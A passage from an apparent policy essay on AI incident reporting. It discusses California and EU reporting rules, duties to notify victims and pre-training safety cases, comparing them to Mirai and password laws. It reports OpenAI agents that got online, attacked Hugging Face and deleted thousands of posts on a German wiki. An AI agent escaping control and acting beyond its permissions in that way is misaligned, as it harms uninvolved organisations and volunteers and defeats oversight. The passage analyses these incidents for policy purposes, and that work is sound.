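OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent that got online in September, and the company reported the incident within a week. Under its new policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement over whether to publish it. But the company still chooses what the public learns, and its safety group may be reluctant to publish an incident that will come up in the next lawsuit.

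### Legal duties to report and to prevent

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how the company meets both sets of rules.

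The California law might not have covered that attack. It requires a report when a loss of control over a model causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company has considerable room to decide that it does not. Both sets of rules send the report to an authority, so the volunteer who was deleting thousands of posts from the German wiki would have learned nothing from it.

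A duty to notify the victim would do more to limit the damage. Many countries already require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. A similar rule could require developers who discover that their agents entered an organisation's systems to warn it within a few days. Small victims also need a way to contact the developer. Internet providers have long published an address for abuse complaints, although many providers answer slowly or not at all.

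Governments have mostly let internet providers decide whether to follow BCP 38, but some now regulate the devices that attackers hijack. Since April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of internet-connected consumer products with a default password that is easy to guess or the same on every unit. This addresses the weakness that let Mirai spread by trying 62 common logins. The ban does not cover products sold before then or manufacturers that sell only in other countries.

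The comparable duty for an AI developer would apply before training or testing begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring companies to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. This addresses a weakness of incident reports, which come after the harm. OpenAI concedes that such documents are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would be more useful if someone outside the company had to approve the document.

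OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to require developers, hosting companies, businesses that offer AI services and users to secure the systems they control. There is a good case for this when the flaw is in the target. Any attacker, not only OpenAI's agents, can exploit a well-known flaw in a government website, and the site's owner can close it to all of them with one fix.

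The proposal is also convenient for a company facing a lawsuit over who should pay. Volunteers who run a small wiki cannot be expected to defend it against thousands of agents that a large company launched. The developer could have prevented those posts with a single restriction that kept its agents from writing to the internet.
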